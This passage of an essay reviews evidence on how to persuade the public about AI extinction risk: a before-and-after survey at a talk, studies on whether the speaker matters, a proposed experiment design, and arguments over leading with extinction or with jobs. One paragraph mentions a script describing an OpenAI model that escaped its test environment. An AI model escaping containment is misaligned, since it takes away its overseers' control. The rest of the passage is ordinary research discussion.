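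The median's rise from 50% to 70% makes the change look bigger than it was, because respondents chose from seven ranges and these figures are the midpoints of two neighbouring ones. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
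| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their estimates the most, which makes sense because they were hearing the arguments for the first time. They also gained the most confidence in their estimates. An hour with one advocate may make people more confident without making them much better informed. However, people rated their familiarity only after the event, when the talk might have changed their view of how much they had known.

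This audience was unusual because it already saw about an even chance of disaster. In a 2023 survey, more than 1,300 AI researchers answered a similar question, without the condition about companies, and their median was 5%. A campaign has to win over people who are less worried than this audience was. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left early because they were unimpressed. The study had no control group, and Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience was self-selected and that people may have felt pressure to give higher numbers.

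Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96%. The survey did not cover what people thought of Soares or whether they planned to act, so the event may have mobilized them in ways the survey could not detect.

### The same words from different people

In 1951 Hovland and Weiss attributed the same article to different sources. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that does this with a warning about AGI or extinction, or one that keeps the speaker the same and varies how certain they sound. The closest studies either are about another subject or change too many things at once.

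Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, varied both message and speaker, but their subject was AI's energy use. They told 2,142 Americans that AI was good or bad for the environment, and named either a scientist or a journalist as the source. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative message lowered people's ratings of AI's environmental impact by 28 points when it came from the scientist and 30 when it came from the journalist. The positive message raised them by about 20 points from either source. The speaker affected only one of the many outcomes they measured, people's interest in an AI-enabled fridge.

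A journalist reporting what scientists have found is not very different from a scientist, and neither has much to gain when the subject is a fridge. The speaker could matter more when the subject is AGI, because a chief executive and a bishop differ far more in knowledge and motive.

Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, showed almost 6,200 Americans quotations about AI without naming the speakers. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV's call for the builders of AI to cultivate "moral discernment", 38% with Sam Altman's hopes for faster scientific progress, and 32% with the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that AI may be the best thing civilization has ever created. The Pope's statement was popular even without his name, but few people would disagree with a call for moral discernment from anyone.

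In July 2026 Engagious tested a script that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the warnings with an account of the OpenAI model that had escaped from its test environment. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and they no longer considered future dangers implausible. This suggests that describing an event can persuade people more than citing famous names. But the groups were small, and Engagious had also rewritten other parts of the script.

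Real resignations are no easier to interpret. Fortune (2026) notes that Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and Ilya Sutskever's from OpenAI did not have quite the same effect as Jacob Coxon's. Coxon was much less famous and much blunter, but AI had also become far more capable by 2026, so one cannot tell whether people were responding to who he was, what he said or the state of AI at the time.

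Researchers could run most of the missing experiment without deceiving anyone. Chief executives and academics signed the same one-sentence statement in 2023, so researchers could truthfully attribute it to Altman or Yoshua Bengio, or show it without a name. They could describe Hinton to one group as a Nobel laureate and to another as a former Google employee. To include a religious leader or a general, they would need a sentence that such a person had also endorsed. To test the effect of the speaker's confidence, they could invent an expert who says that AI "could", "probably will" or "will almost certainly" escape human control, and tell participants afterwards that the expert was fictional.

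The sample would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual threshold of significance, researchers need roughly

people per group = 16 × (standard deviation)² / (difference)²

Assuming that extinction estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 1,100 people per group, or 6,600 for six speakers. A study with two groups of 50, the size the Observatory used, would reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more. Asking people for their estimates both before and after they hear the arguments would help, because it removes some of the variation between them.

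Participants would then estimate the danger and rate the speaker's competence and honesty separately. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) points out that people's ratings of political messages do not always match how far the messages change their views, so researchers need both kinds of answer. To measure mobilization, they could let participants donate part of their payment or send a real letter. Asking the same people again a month later would show whether the effect had lasted and whether a distrusted speaker's warning had become more persuasive.

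### Extinction first, or nearer harms first

Campaigners who fear extinction disagree about whether to say so at the start. Trippenbach and colleagues would begin with jobs, children and relationships. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They also note that few people searched Google for "AI regulation" after the open letters of 2023 or that year's summit in Britain, but that searches rose in August 2025, when a teenager's suicide linked to a chatbot was widely reported.

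Under this plan, anger about present harms would lead to rules that also help against the larger danger, such as safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that the anger might instead lead only to parental controls, and that nobody has tested their psychological explanation on AI.

One part of that explanation, that people shut out talk of death, fits the experiments badly. Extinction headlines raised people's ratings of catastrophic risk in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, and Roniger's frightening article worked best. People seem able to take in the claim, but most of the voters who expected extinction in Jain's poll still gave priority to other issues.

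Leading with jobs also carries risks. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) analyses in-survey experiments on more than 1,000 political videos and finds that populist messages about AI increased support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did. Its sample script says that AI is projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, calls that claim false and says that research on employment does not come close to supporting it. A campaign that exaggerates job losses to prevent extinction may damage its credibility on both subjects. It could also turn AI safety into a Democratic cause, which would hurt anyone who needs Republican votes.

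One reason to state the extinction claim outright is honesty. Soares and Yudkowsky want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, and a law that protects children from chatbots would not do that. If campaigners talk about jobs when their real concern is extinction, an opponent who notices can fairly ask what else they are leaving out. The evidence is also somewhat encouraging, since the frightening article increased support for a pause the most, and at Harvard the views of newcomers changed the most.

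Opponents say such talk is dangerous. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed the rhetoric of "doomers" after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. Lehane has an obvious interest in discrediting them, and one attack is weak evidence of how the millions of people who have heard the claim respond to it. But a person who believes a company is about to kill everyone could consider violence justified, so campaigners have good reason to reject violence explicitly.

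Campaigners can also combine the two approaches, as Engagious did in its most convincing script. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that going on to discuss catastrophe would not make listeners forget the present problems.

For now, nearer harms seem the better focus for a group seeking signatures on a petition about AI in general, while a group that wants people to believe in the risk of extinction will have to tell them about it. Both conclusions are tentative, because the studies that favour arguments about jobs and children measured what people say would move them, while the studies of extinction arguments mostly measured belief. A campaign group could compare the two approaches directly by sending each message to a random half of its mailing list and counting how many people in each half call their representative.
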